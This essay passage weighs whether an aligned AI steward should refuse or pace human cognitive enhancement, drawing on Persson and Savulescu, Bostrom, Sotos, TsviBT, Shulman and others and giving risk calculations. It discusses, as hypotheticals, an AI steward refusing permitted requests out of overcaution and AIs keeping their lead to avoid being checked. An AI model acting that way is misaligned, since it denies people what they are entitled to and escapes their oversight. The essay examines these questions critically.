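Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, agrees that a greater chance of destroying humanity would be a strong reason against cognitive enhancement. But she thinks Persson and Savulescu face a dilemma, because biological moral enhancement will need a lot of new science, and cognitive enhancement may be the quickest way to get it. If people avoid cognitive enhancement because it is dangerous, they also give up their best chance of the moral improvement that would make it safe.

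Fenton also thinks they underrate the benefits of scientific progress. They had compared it to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which it would be almost crazy to enter. On this view, progress slightly improves a quality of life that is already high, but also slightly raises the risk of death. Fenton replies that many people's quality of life is not high, and that people who live with disease, disability, crop failure or a changing climate could gain enormously.

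Her main example of a danger that enhancement might prevent is climate change. More able scientists might find ways to reverse the effects of carbon, and more able economists might persuade brighter politicians to adopt cleaner energy. She says we will almost certainly not find a solution without enhancement. She gives no evidence for "almost certainly", and the claim looks too strong, since people of ordinary ability already know how to cut emissions. Her wider point doesn't depend on it. If enhancing nobody also risks ruin, showing that enhancement risks ruin is not enough to justify refusing it.

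Persson and Savulescu replied to Fenton by defending the special weight they give to even very slight risks of major catastrophe. Many people share that attitude, but it doesn't settle the matter, because it applies equally to catastrophes that enhanced people would cause and to those they would prevent. Persson and Savulescu have also suggested, more tentatively, that technology has been for the worse overall since it first made ultimate harm possible, and will be until people can handle it responsibly. *The current debate*, an article on the exchange, considers their reply to Fenton largely successful but says they never addressed her point that moral enhancement depends on scientific progress. It proposes integrating cognitive and moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu similarly reply to Harris that we can speed up science through cognitive enhancement and direct some of it towards moral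 enhancement.

Fenton's case is weaker if there is a steward, because she assumes that humans must solve humanity's problems. If the steward can repair the climate and design vaccines, the woman's enhancement would add much less to everyone's safety, though she might still notice a danger that the steward had missed or caused. The steward also weakens Persson and Savulescu's fourth claim. A machine that can make someone a thousand times more capable can probably find out how to make people kinder too. It couldn't keep citing the lack of moral enhancement as a reason to refuse her unless it could explain why moral enhancement was so much harder.

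### Whether ability and character come together

If greater ability made people better, a steward would have less to fear from it. Carter and Gordon argue that cognitive and moral enhancement are not fully separate aims. On their account, cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which takes more than knowledge. Their example is Derek, who memorises so many sports statistics that he neglects his relationships and can't make sensible everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people but lacks wisdom. According to Carter and Gordon, nearly everyone who writes about wisdom thinks that a wicked person can't be wise, so making people wiser would also make them better.

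They also make the connection from the other direction. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen emotions such as gratitude and a proper sense of injustice. On many accounts, emotions include judgements. Being angry with someone, for example, involves thinking he has wronged you. If so, improving people's moral emotions requires improving some of their thinking.

Carter and Gordon's conclusion weakens any policy of simply promoting moral enhancement and banning cognitive enhancement. It is much less reassuring for the woman's neighbours, because it depends on counting wisdom among the aims of cognitive enhancement, and Carter and Gordon accept that cognitive enhancement doesn't guarantee moral enhancement. Hardware that ran the woman's mind a thousand times faster would make her vastly more capable without necessarily making her any wiser. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* (Pavarini,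 McKeown and Singh, 2018) makes the more concrete claim that improving a morally neutral ability, such as attention span, can improve moral behaviour. Whether more able people do less harm has to be judged from the studies of real people.

Harris sees cognitive enhancement as one of the few reliable ways to improve morals, together with education and upbringing. He argues that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs about other groups, which better reasoning can correct. Persson and Savulescu agree that better reasoning helps, but say that realising racism is false does not remove every xenophobic reaction. They add that people often fail to do what they know is right, as Harris admits, and more knowledge would not help when the problem is motivation.

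Biomedical moral enhancement could also go wrong. Nicholas Agar argues in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* that significant biomedical attempts to improve moral motivation would almost inevitably make people morally worse in some way, by producing unbalanced excesses in moral thinking. Harris similarly worries about dulling hostile emotions, since someone who felt no strong aversion to a person who had tortured her family would not be a better person for it. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge the risks but point out that cognitive enhancement is risky too.

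Harris also objects on grounds of freedom. People must be "free to fall", he says, quoting Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement leaves people free on either view of freedom. If freedom is compatible with our actions being fully determined, moral enhancement merely causes people to do what they think is right more often, as good people already do. If freedom requires that our actions are not fully determined, moral enhancement can't fully control what people do. This is a reasonable defence of moral enhancement, but the second half weakens the claim that it would make powerful people safe. If moral enhancement can't be fully effective, some enhanced people may still choose to cause ultimate harm, and a few would be enough. Harris likewise notes that his opponents want to eliminate the risk by a means that could only reduce it.

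Harris adds that he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival. He can make that choice for himself, but the woman's neighbours may disagree, and her enhancement puts their lives at risk as well as her own.

In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese propose two stages to get round these difficulties. At first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would receive the more powerful cognitive enhancements, under regulation. Once they had found a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept the moral kind first. The first stage paces enhancement by limiting who receives it, but good researchers aren't necessarily trustworthy. A steward that could do the research itself could skip to the second stage and offer the woman her thousandfold increase on condition that it also made her kinder. She might reasonably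 ask exactly what the moral enhancement would change, in case it also made her more obedient.

Carter and Gordon suggest dropping the labels. For each proposed enhancement, they would ask whether it is likely to make people treat each other better or worse, and whether it increases the risk that someone will create or use destructive technology. A steward could reach different answers for a better memory, a longer attention span and a thousandfold increase in speed.

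### How the risk grows with numbers

None of these arguments gives any idea of how many enhanced people would be too many, but a simple calculation can. Suppose that N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same small chance, r, of causing one in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that a particular person causes none that year is 1 − r. The chance that all N cause none is (1 − r)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

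1 − (1 − r)^N

Over T years, the exponent becomes N × T. When r is small, the answer depends almost entirely on N × r × T, the number of catastrophes we would expect if the world could survive more than one.

Suppose r, the yearly chance that any one enhanced person causes a catastrophe, is 1 in 100 million. With a million enhanced people, the yearly risk is about 1%. Over a century, the expected number of catastrophes is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. With ten thousand enhanced people, the risk over a century is about 1%. If all eight billion people alive had the same power and the same r, we would expect 80 catastrophes a year. Persson and Savulescu's third claim, that a tiny proportion of dangerous people can be enough, is right if the population is large enough.

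For the woman alone, N is 1, and the risk she poses over a century is one in a million. Many people would accept that risk for a large benefit, particularly if she might use her abilities to help them. A steward that refused her because of r alone would have to believe that she was much more dangerous than this, or that it could not enhance her without enhancing everyone who asked. The second reason might be sound, but it applies more to the hundred-thousandth applicant than to her. It could justify a queue or a limit on numbers, but not refusing everyone.

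### What pacing, selection and defence would change

We can split r into the chance that a given person tries to cause a catastrophe in a given year and the chance that the attempt succeeds. If one person in a million tries each year, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, r is again 1 in 100 million. Pacing lowers N, selection lowers the chance that an enhanced person will try, and defence lowers the chance of success. Since the three numbers multiply, a tenfold reduction in any of them has the same effect. Selecting for good character would do little to prevent accidents, because nobody intends them.

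Selection could be very effective if most of the danger came from a few people. A hundred people who each had a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing a catastrophe would create as much risk as a million people at 1 in 100 million. But finding the hundred would be hard. Suppose that 100 of a million applicants would eventually attempt a catastrophe, and that a test identified 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Refusing everyone flagged would cut the risk over a century from 63% to about 10%, but it would exclude nearly 10,000 harmless people, about 111 for each dangerous person caught. A steward that could read minds would do better, and so might one that had known the applicants for years.

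Defences have to improve as the number of people they guard against grows. If the number of enhanced people doubles every year, the chance that an attempt succeeds must halve every year to hold the yearly risk steady. After ten years, there would be 1,024 times as many enhanced people, and a success rate that started at one in a hundred would have to fall to about one in a hundred thousand. If further enhancement also doubled each attacker's chance of success every year, defences would have to become four times as effective each year.

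A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century and to near certainty over a thousand years, so long-term safety requires the yearly risk to keep falling. If it started at 1% and halved every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be about 14%.

The effect of pacing depends on whether defence improves in the meantime. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe within a century of the first enhancements, with r starting at 1 in 100 million. In the first row, the steward enhances a million people at once. In the second, it enhances 10,000 a year until it reaches a million.

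| | Attempts stay as likely to succeed | Success rate halves every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One million people at once | 63% | 13% |
| 10,000 more people each year | 40% | 2% |

Pacing alone lowers the risk over the century from 63% to 40%, but the century still ends with a million enhanced people and a yearly risk of 1%, the same as without pacing. Most of the benefit comes from using the time to improve defences. A steward that paced enhancement but did nothing to prepare for the next step would mainly be postponing the danger. If it justified the delay as time to prepare, people could ask what preparations it had made so far.

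### Sotos and the lifetime of civilisations

The physician John Sotos applied much the same calculation to whole civilisations in *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations* (2019). He wanted to estimate how long a society with advanced biotechnology would last, partly because short lifetimes might explain why we have not heard from aliens. His model uses the number of people able to end civilisation and the yearly chance that each of them does so. He shows that a civilisation's expected lifetime is less than 1 divided by the product of these two numbers. If a million people each have a 1 in 100 million chance per year of ending civilisation, the upper limit is 100 years.

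Sotos used data from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, to estimate how many people might have the power to end civilisation. He found that human civilisation would have a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about how people behave. He also calculated that only about one civilisation in 10^24 would remain after 80 median survival times, because the number remaining halves with each one.

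The bleak prediction depends largely on its assumptions. Few people who can do advanced biology could end civilisation, and nobody knows what fraction could. If both quantities stay constant, however small, every civilisation must eventually collapse because the yearly risk never falls. A society that improved its defences fast enough would escape this outcome. Sotos did not assume that anybody was superhuman, so if his numbers were anywhere near right, the steward would already be facing most of the danger when the woman made her request, and refusing her would do little to reduce it.

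### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited capacity to stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thinks it would be unreasonable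 to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and enhancement would affect each of them differently.

| Bostrom's name | What goes wrong | What enhanced people might change |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people bring it about | They might discover the easy method, or manage without one |
| Safe first strike | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have a reason to do it | They might become such actors, or negotiate better |
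| Worse global warming | Many people each do a little damage, and together they cause devastation | They might each do more damage, or find a cleaner alternative |
| Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody foresees | They might reach it sooner, or foresee it |

Persson and Savulescu's third claim is about "easy nukes", weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make. A steward that feared a state could launch a nuclear first strike without retaliation would have more reason to look at rivalries than at intelligence, because people of ordinary ability already run the states that own nuclear weapons. The worry about hidden dangers depends least on bad motives. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had this worry when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. More able physicists might have done the calculation more reliably, but they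 might also have built the bomb sooner.

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. His example of such policing is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers intervene when the system detects something suspicious. Refusing enhancement would be an indirect way of restricting technological development.

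Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives the steward less support than it may seem to. A steward that can see what people are doing and enforce its decisions worldwide already supplies the policing and the governance, so the condition that makes vulnerabilities so dangerous has ended or nearly ended. If the steward cited Bostrom when it refused the woman, it would have to explain why its own existence didn't solve the problem. It might answer that its protections work against people but would fail against someone a thousand times more capable. That could be true, but it is a claim about the strength of its safeguards and doesn't follow from the hypothesis.

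### Well-meaning people who misjudge

Enhanced people could also cause a catastrophe by doing what they sincerely thought was good. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the result might help people defend themselves, but it might also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think it too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

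When any member of a group can act alone, the decision depends on whoever is most optimistic. Suppose an action would be harmful, and ten well-meaning people each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that none of them makes the mistake is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them acts. With a hundred people, that chance is more than 99%. To be as safe together as one person with a 5% error rate, ten people would each need an error rate of about half a percent.

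Enhancement could both lower and raise the risk in this example. More able people will probably misjudge less often, which lowers the 5%, but more people will be able to carry out large, irreversible projects alone, which raises the ten. Moral enhancement would do little to reduce this risk, because everyone in the example already means well. It might even make things slightly worse if kinder people felt a stronger duty to act.

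The remedies don't require limiting ability. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position discuss the decision, defer to the group or vote. If at least six of the ten had to agree, and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong decision would drop from 40% to about three in a million. A steward could let people become as capable as they liked but limit their acts by requiring a majority to agree to anything irreversible.

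The same reasoning applies to vetoes. If any one person can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and good projects fail too often. A steward that alone decides who may be enhanced avoids the curse of many independent actors. But nobody can outvote it when it is too cautious, so if it had a 5% chance of misjudging the woman's case, she would have a 5% chance of getting the wrong answer.

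### Where the models are weakest

Nobody knows r, even roughly, and the answer depends on it almost completely. If r were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100 million, ten thousand enhanced people would be as dangerous as the million in the first example. If it were 1 in 10 billion, a million people would create a risk of only 1% in a century. A steward that chose its own r could justify almost any policy, so anyone checking its reasoning would first have to ask for the evidence behind that number.

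A cautious trial would not provide the evidence directly. If the steward enhanced 10,000 people and saw no catastrophe in ten years, it could be 95% confident only that r was below about 3 in 100,000, which is 3,000 times the value in the example. Showing that r was below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million person-years without a catastrophe, such as 3 million people for a century. The steward would learn much more from failed attempts, thefts of dangerous material and serious accidents, which are more common. If one person in a million attempts to cause a catastrophe each year, a million people would produce about one attempt a year. A pacing scheme could tie the next step to how many such events had occurred and how easily the steward had stopped them. People below parity could follow at least some of that evidence.

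The formula also assumes that people act independently, and enhanced people might not. A thousand copies of one person would share her character, at least at first, so either nearly all of them would be dangerous or nearly none would. The chance that any of them attacked would then be lower than the formula gives for a thousand strangers with the same average r. But if they did attack, they would work together and might succeed where one would fail. Extremist ideas can also spread, and one attack can inspire others. In both cases attacks would cluster in certain years, so a long quiet period would be less reassuring than it looked.

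Perhaps most importantly, the formula counts every enhanced person as a possible attacker and none as a defender. If doubling the number of enhanced people also halved each attack's chance of success, the total risk would stay the same. If that chance fell by more than half, the total risk would fall. Harris and Fenton expect something like this, and cite cures, vaccines and climate science. Persson and Savulescu expect attackers to keep the advantage because harming is easier than helping.

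Neither side offers a measurement, and the answer probably differs by weapon. Nielsen points out that whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on its surroundings. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune, and a missile is less dangerous if people developed a shield against it first. He also thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever else people have invented. More defenders would hardly help against these, and a steward would have to stop people from discovering or using them at all. The danger from other recipes would depend a good deal on who became more capable first. A steward that first enhanced people who work on vaccines and detection, and then everyone else, might have both a larger N and a lower risk.

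## Whether enhanced people could escape accountability or undo safeguards

Destructive power is the most obvious security reason for refusing an enhancement, but an aligned AI might have two others that apply even if no one wants to do harm. Ordinary people might become unable to hold an enhanced person to the rules they live by themselves. The enhanced person might also weaken a protection that others still needed, perhaps believing she had good reasons.

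### Rules made for ordinary abilities

To hold someone accountable, a tax inspector has to be able to follow her financial records, and a jury has to be able to follow the evidence. Both would struggle with someone who thought a thousand times faster than they did, even if she never broke a law on purpose and just did things they couldn't understand.

The blogger TsviBT, who wrote the *Overview* of amplification methods and works on developing them, explores this problem in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2025). "HIA" means human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" is the risk that advanced AI kills everyone. He lists every reason he can think of why more intelligent people might increase that risk, and warns that he does not believe many of them as stated. He considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, available to anyone who wants them.

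TsviBT calls one of these reasons "regulatory escape". Enhancement would most speed up work that depends on difficult ideas, such as AI research. Regulation depends more on slow work, such as explaining a danger to the public, giving people time to take it in and negotiating laws. Most people already alive would gain little from enhancement, so they would not do this work any faster. He suspects control would fail at a threshold, once researchers' ability to continue exceeded regulators' ability to stop them. He compares this to tax evasion and media piracy.

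Regulators could lose the ability to keep up with enhanced people with little warning. Suppose they start with eight times the capability they need to keep up with a group of researchers. If the researchers' capability doubles every two years and the regulators' every four, the regulators' margin halves every four years and disappears after twelve. A review in the tenth year would find no violations. The size of the margin would be a much better guide to the risk of failure than the number of violations so far.

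TsviBT also describes how enhanced people could escape accountability without a race. Society has learned through long practice how to persuade people, teach them values, notice when they are lying or overconfident, and punish them. These skills might work badly on people far outside the ordinary range. He adds that society might fail to offer such people companionship or a good place in the world, and might seem so badly run to them that they felt justified in disrupting it.

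An AI steward would not be as slow as human regulators, so an enhanced person could escape its enforcement only by outpacing it. But people usually pass laws after seeing what goes wrong, and enhanced people would do things that no law covered. If unenhanced legislators still decided what to forbid, they would fall behind however quickly the steward enforced the rules. The steward could address this by enhancing judges, auditors and legislators before the people they oversee.

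TsviBT's argument about disruption also favours pacing over withholding. He suggests that institutions suit the conditions they grew up in, and that rapid change moves society out of those conditions faster than institutions can adjust. His objection is to the speed of change, so it doesn't show that any particular level of ability is too high. A steward that relied on this argument should be able to say which institutions were still adjusting.

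### The first people to receive it

If a large early group gained a great deal from enhancement, its members might form a close community. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists this as a danger because they might make the same mistakes at the same time and do less to correct one another. They might also be overconfident, and other people might trust them too much. They could then wrongly persuade society to let them build advanced AI, which would concentrate power in one group without anyone planning it.

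The first people to be enhanced might also tend to be reckless or overconfident, since they would have gone ahead despite several good reasons for caution. Hostility from everyone else could then make them antisocial. This is a guess by TsviBT, and people also volunteer early for new medical treatments out of generosity or desperation. But a steward that enhanced people in the order they asked would be selecting for eagerness.

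Limiting how many people are enhanced each year can make it easier for them to escape accountability or undo safeguards. Enhancing 10,000 people a year would give defences time to improve, but it would also create a small elite that could use its head start to shape the rules for everyone enhanced later. Giving everyone a small enhancement at the same time would avoid creating an elite, but it would make many people slightly more dangerous at once. An aligned AI might reasonably start with small enhancements for everyone, and limit the number of recipients only for enhancements large enough to let one person do irreparable harm.

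TsviBT's broadest worry is that enhancement would make people "more capable but not wiser". He points out that a three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength and self-control wouldn't do much harm, but that gaining only the strength would be disastrous. The analogy fits any method that raises IQ, which researchers can measure, without improving judgement. It supports delaying enhancement better than banning it, though. Children eventually become as strong as adults, and parents restrain them in the meantime because they expect self-control to develop too.

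It is uncertain whether enhanced people would develop good judgement. One commenter on the essay estimates that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, notes that almost none of them work on the dangers of advanced AI, and concludes that strategic good sense has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Another commenter thinks the estimate is too high because the IQ scale comes from rich countries, but the argument would work with a few million. A better objection is that many intelligent people may have considered those dangers and disagreed, or had other work they cared about. TsviBT replied that good strategy probably takes both intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified, and that greater intelligence would still help people who had those traits.

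### Conflict between enhanced and ordinary people

Some lawyers fear open conflict between enhanced and unenhanced people. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed an international treaty that would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one carrying deliberate heritable changes. They argue that human rights rest on membership of a single species, and they warn in the treaty's preamble that a new species or subspecies "could easily lead to genocide or slavery". Annas had made a similar argument in *The Man on the Moon, Immortality and Other Millennial Myths*, citing the Crusades and the long human habit of labelling enemies subhuman to justify killing them.

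Enhanced and unenhanced people could mistreat each other. The preamble also expresses concern that people with altered genes would lose their own rights. In a discussion of *New cause area*, TsviBT's post urging charitable donors to support intelligence amplification, a commenter imagines that Bulgarians embrace genetic enhancement and Romanians ban it. The commenter expects the Bulgarians to look down on the Romanians and treat them as people have treated other groups they thought inferior. TsviBT replied that enhanced children would vary a great deal and overlap with everyone else, so there would be no clear line between the groups. He also wants the technology to be cheap and widely available.

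The strength of that reply depends on the size of the gain. If two groups have the same spread of IQ scores but the enhanced group's average is 15 points higher, a randomly chosen ordinary person will outscore a randomly chosen enhanced person about 24% of the time. With a 30-point gap this falls to 8%, and with a 50-point gap to about 1%. After a thousandfold increase in speed there would be no overlap, and anyone could tell the groups apart.

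A steward could prevent most of this violence without limiting anyone's abilities, because massacre and enslavement are easy to recognise. A limit on acts that protected both groups would work for as long as the steward could enforce it. Annas and colleagues wrote for a world with no such enforcer. A ban on altering embryos would not apply to an adult who wanted to change only herself.

Annas and colleagues also argue that anyone who proposes a dangerous activity should have to prove that it is more likely to do good than harm. If the steward imposed that burden on the woman, she could not meet it, because only the steward can make the necessary forecast. But they would leave the decision to a body representing everyone on the planet, and by that standard the steward should not decide alone.

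### One person in many copies

Digital people would raise harder problems of accountability. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects that if people who ran as software could copy themselves freely, competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies that are each willing to be deleted for the group's sake. Such a group could save a copy of its best worker at her most alert, run it for a short task, delete it, then start again from the saved copy. Workers who wanted to go on living could not match the group's productivity, and in an unregulated market they might no longer earn enough to pay for the hardware they ran on.

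Shulman does not think a copy would need unusual beliefs to accept deletion. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who holds that view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier ready to die for her country might also be ready to do so millions of times, as long as other copies of her could carry on her life's work.

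Such a group would be hard to deter. In Shulman's example, a country could destroy its rival in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of its own inhabitants. People who care about their own lives would see that as a disaster. A superorganism could treat it as a temporary loss of staff and replace them with new hardware. Shulman notes that, in standard economic models, an economy of digital workers could double every few weeks. A population that doubled every three weeks would recover from a 90% loss in about ten weeks.

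Ordinary punishments would fail in a similar way. Prison deters a person partly because she has only one life to spend there. A court could fine the whole family of copies for one copy's crime, but that would punish copies who had separated from the offender years earlier and knew nothing about it.

Copies with identical, stable motives could also staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force. Shulman suggests that there might be one official for every other resident, and that replacing each official with a fresh copy after a short period of work would keep their motives from changing. Such a government could create a permanent totalitarian state. But he argues that it could also uphold a liberal constitution, prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction, or enforce a treaty between countries that distrust each other, using inspection teams with copies from each side. A steward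 should therefore ask who controls the copies, whether anyone else can inspect what they do, and how many there are.

Delay carries risks here too. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that brain emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If people waited until hardware was much faster, the first digital person might run very fast and in many copies from the start. A steward that withheld digital enhancement while computers improved could therefore make the eventual step more dangerous. It could avoid this by limiting each person's computing power, but that would be a way of pacing enhancement, so it might as well start early.

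Eckersley and Sandberg also think that the safety of emulation depends heavily on computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if people can enforce their ownership of computing power, and more destabilising if computing power is easy to steal. A steward might be able to guarantee that ownership and so remove much of the danger it would otherwise cite.

### Protections that only some people need

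The woman might also undo a safeguard by building a second superintelligence. If its aims differed from the steward's, it could challenge the steward and every protection that depends on it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes "Red" AI research, which relies on huge and expensive training runs, from "Blue" research, which explores new ideas and needs much less equipment. Regulators can find large data centres, but they have trouble even defining Blue research. TsviBT thinks enhancement would speed up Blue research more than Red, because Blue research depends on difficult ideas. If he is right, monitoring computing centres would become a less and less effective way for the steward to enforce its ban as people became more able.

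The same essay argues that enhancement would help people build powerful AI more than it would help them make it safe. Many people can work on AI capabilities in parallel and test their ideas on existing systems, but safety research allows fewer useful experiments, and its results tend to depend on one another. Many fairly bright people would therefore mostly speed up capabilities, while safety would gain most from a few extremely able people. This argument is less worrying if an aligned steward already exists, because somebody has built at least one safe and powerful AI and the steward might be able to explain how. The remaining danger would come from people who wanted a rival AI that served their own purposes.

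An enhanced person could also undo a safeguard lawfully. People usually keep up protections that they need themselves. Legislators breathe the same air and catch the same diseases as everyone else, so they have a personal reason to limit pollution and control pathogens. A digital person wouldn't, because she has no lungs and can't catch diseases. If digital people became a majority, they might vote to relax controls on pathogens because the controls slowed down research, or to cover farmland with solar panels. They might do this without hating biological people, by giving them too little weight.

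Digital people might need some other protections even more than everyone else does. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* mentions a suggestion from the book *The Age of Em* that they might live in a few giant cities, where a handful of large bombs could kill them all. They would then have a strong reason to keep a ban on bombs. So the safeguards most at risk are the ones enhanced people could do without.

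A steward could protect those safeguards by requiring the consent of most of the people who still depended on a protection before anyone removed it. The woman's abilities could grow, but her vote on air quality would count for less once she no longer needed to breathe. This rule would fail only if she could persuade biological people to give up something they needed, or get around the rule altogether, and the steward would have to explain why it couldn't prevent that.

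### Whether her values would last

The steward may know the woman well and trust her completely, but a large enhancement might change what she cares about. Her years of honest dealings would then be weaker evidence of how she would behave afterwards than they seem.

Shulman describes how such a change could happen without anyone choosing it for its own sake. Digital people could test alterations to their own software, and some might raise productivity but also increase the risk of insanity or a change in values. In a highly competitive economy, anyone who refused these alterations would fall behind, so everyone might have to accept them. After many rounds, the population might contain nothing that earlier generations would have valued. Shulman thinks we might do best to choose and test the first digital people carefully and to encourage benevolence in them.

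Even if a steward that controlled resources removed the competitive pressure, an enhancement could still alter a person's values directly. A thousandfold increase amounts to about ten doublings. Suppose each doubling carries a 2% chance of a serious change in values that would go unnoticed without a careful examination. The chance of at least one such change over ten doublings is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If an examination after each doubling caught nine out of ten of these changes, the chance of missing one would fall to about 2%. A single thousandfold leap would allow only one check, of a mind far stranger than the last one the examiners had understood.

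Examinations would work less well against gradual drift. Each version of her might approve of the next, even if the tenth held values that would have horrified the first. If she were digital and consented, the steward could keep an earlier version of her and ask that version about the later one. Disapproval wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong, since adults often care about things that would have bored them at ten, and most don't regard this as damage. The security question is only whether she still accepts limits on what she may do to other people.

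### Why more able people might be safer neighbours

TsviBT believes that enhancement would reduce the risk from AI. One of his reasons, given in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, is the "reversal test". He thinks people would not be safer if everyone became less intelligent, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so an increase would probably make people safer. He says this isn't really a proof. In part 2, he notes that institutions may suit the present level, in which case a change in either direction would be disruptive. That explains why the change might be difficult, but it is little reason to oppose a higher level once people have adjusted to it.

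TsviBT also accepts Persson and Savulescu's claim that harming is easier than helping, and concludes from it that helping needs more intelligence. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but curing her takes someone who knows exactly where to cut and what to do next. Some important tasks also allow only one attempt, so people have to understand them in advance instead of learning from failure. On this argument, extra intelligence should help good projects more than destructive ones.

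This argument works well for harms that are already easy to cause. A person who can already start a fire gains little as an arsonist from a higher IQ, while the people who design fire-resistant buildings could gain a lot. The argument works less well for harms that no one can yet cause, such as the undiscovered "recipes for ruin" that Nielsen fears, because lack of ability is what prevents them and enhancement would remove that barrier.

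TsviBT also argues that wide access would protect people from a dangerous minority. When only a few people have a powerful technology, they can escape everyone else's moral judgement, but when everybody has it, the majority is better able to restrain those who break its rules. This argument is the strongest reply to his own worry about regulatory escape, because wide access would enhance the regulators too. But it depends on defence keeping up with attack, since even a very able majority may not stop a single irreversible act in time.

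His other reasons are more speculative. He expects smarter people to create more abundance, which would weaken the case for gambling on advanced AI. He also expects smarter AI researchers to see the danger of their own work, though he admits that intelligent people can deceive themselves. He says that if society reliably used intelligence for bad ends, that would itself be an enormous problem, and solving it would probably take more intelligence. A steward would already provide abundance and prevent reckless AI projects, so these benefits would matter less in its world.

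*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a more direct defence. They want governments to halt the race to build a superintelligence, and enhanced researchers then to work out how to build one that can be trusted. They argue that augmented humans would pose no major "human alignment" problem because they would have essentially the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and the most intelligent people already share ordinary human kindness. An AI that had only learned to sound human might have nothing like this underneath.

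Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim about people one or two steps beyond scientists like Einstein. They expect any remaining problems to be manageable if these people start out visibly altruistic, become more intelligent slowly and work in a well-designed institution. They call it entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab. They also note that these researchers wouldn't have to keep their minds intact while growing millions of times larger. The argument gives a steward good reason to allow modest enhancement and to choose its first recipients carefully. It supports the woman's thousandfold increase much less, because the similarity it relies on might not survive such a change.

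Nobody has tested any of these arguments on people with abilities beyond the present human range. Most of the worries about accountability grow with the size of the gain, and most of the reassurances weaken. That would favour being generous with small gains and cautious with large ones, but the threshold depends on what the steward can handle.

### A steward with a small lead

How dangerous the woman would be depends on how far ahead of her the steward is. Capability is hard to measure, but thinking speed and the number of minds at work can be combined into a total. The table gives the steward's total output as a number of ordinary people and compares it with the woman's output after a thousandfold increase.

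| Steward's output, in ordinary people | The woman compared with the steward | People at her level needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ten times greater | One is more than enough |
| 1,000 | Equal | One |
| 1 million | One thousandth | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | One billionth | 1 billion |

In the first row, the steward could not restrain her by its own efforts, so all its limits on her acts would depend on her accepting them. If its safeguards were the only thing preventing an engineered plague, it would have a serious security reason to refuse her.

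In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that the first generally capable AIs might see how dangerous it is to create something much more intelligent than themselves, and push for a pause until somebody knows how to do it safely. That might take decades. During the pause, the AIs would have no overwhelming advantage over people equipped with AI of their own, and there could be conflict. They would still have some advantages over biological humans of equal intelligence, since they could think faster, copy themselves and combine what many copies had learned. Digital enhancement would give a person much the same advantages, so an AI in this position has more reason to fear it than any other kind of enhancement.

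A steward with a small lead also has the most to gain from more capable people. It probably makes mistakes that slightly more capable humans could catch, and it may need help with the problem that stops it from growing safely, which is the work Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind for enhanced researchers. A gain of 30 IQ points would not let anyone overpower it. So it has a good case for refusing a thousandfold increase but a poor one for refusing modest increases, and refusing both would suggest that it didn't want anyone checking its work.

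The AI's reason for refusing the larger increase would also be temporary. It could lift the restriction once it found a safe way to increase its own capabilities, or once its safeguards no longer depended on being more capable than everyone else. Goertzel's Nanny, designed to keep its lead for 200 years while barely improving itself, would have reason to keep the restriction for its entire term.

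### A steward with an enormous lead

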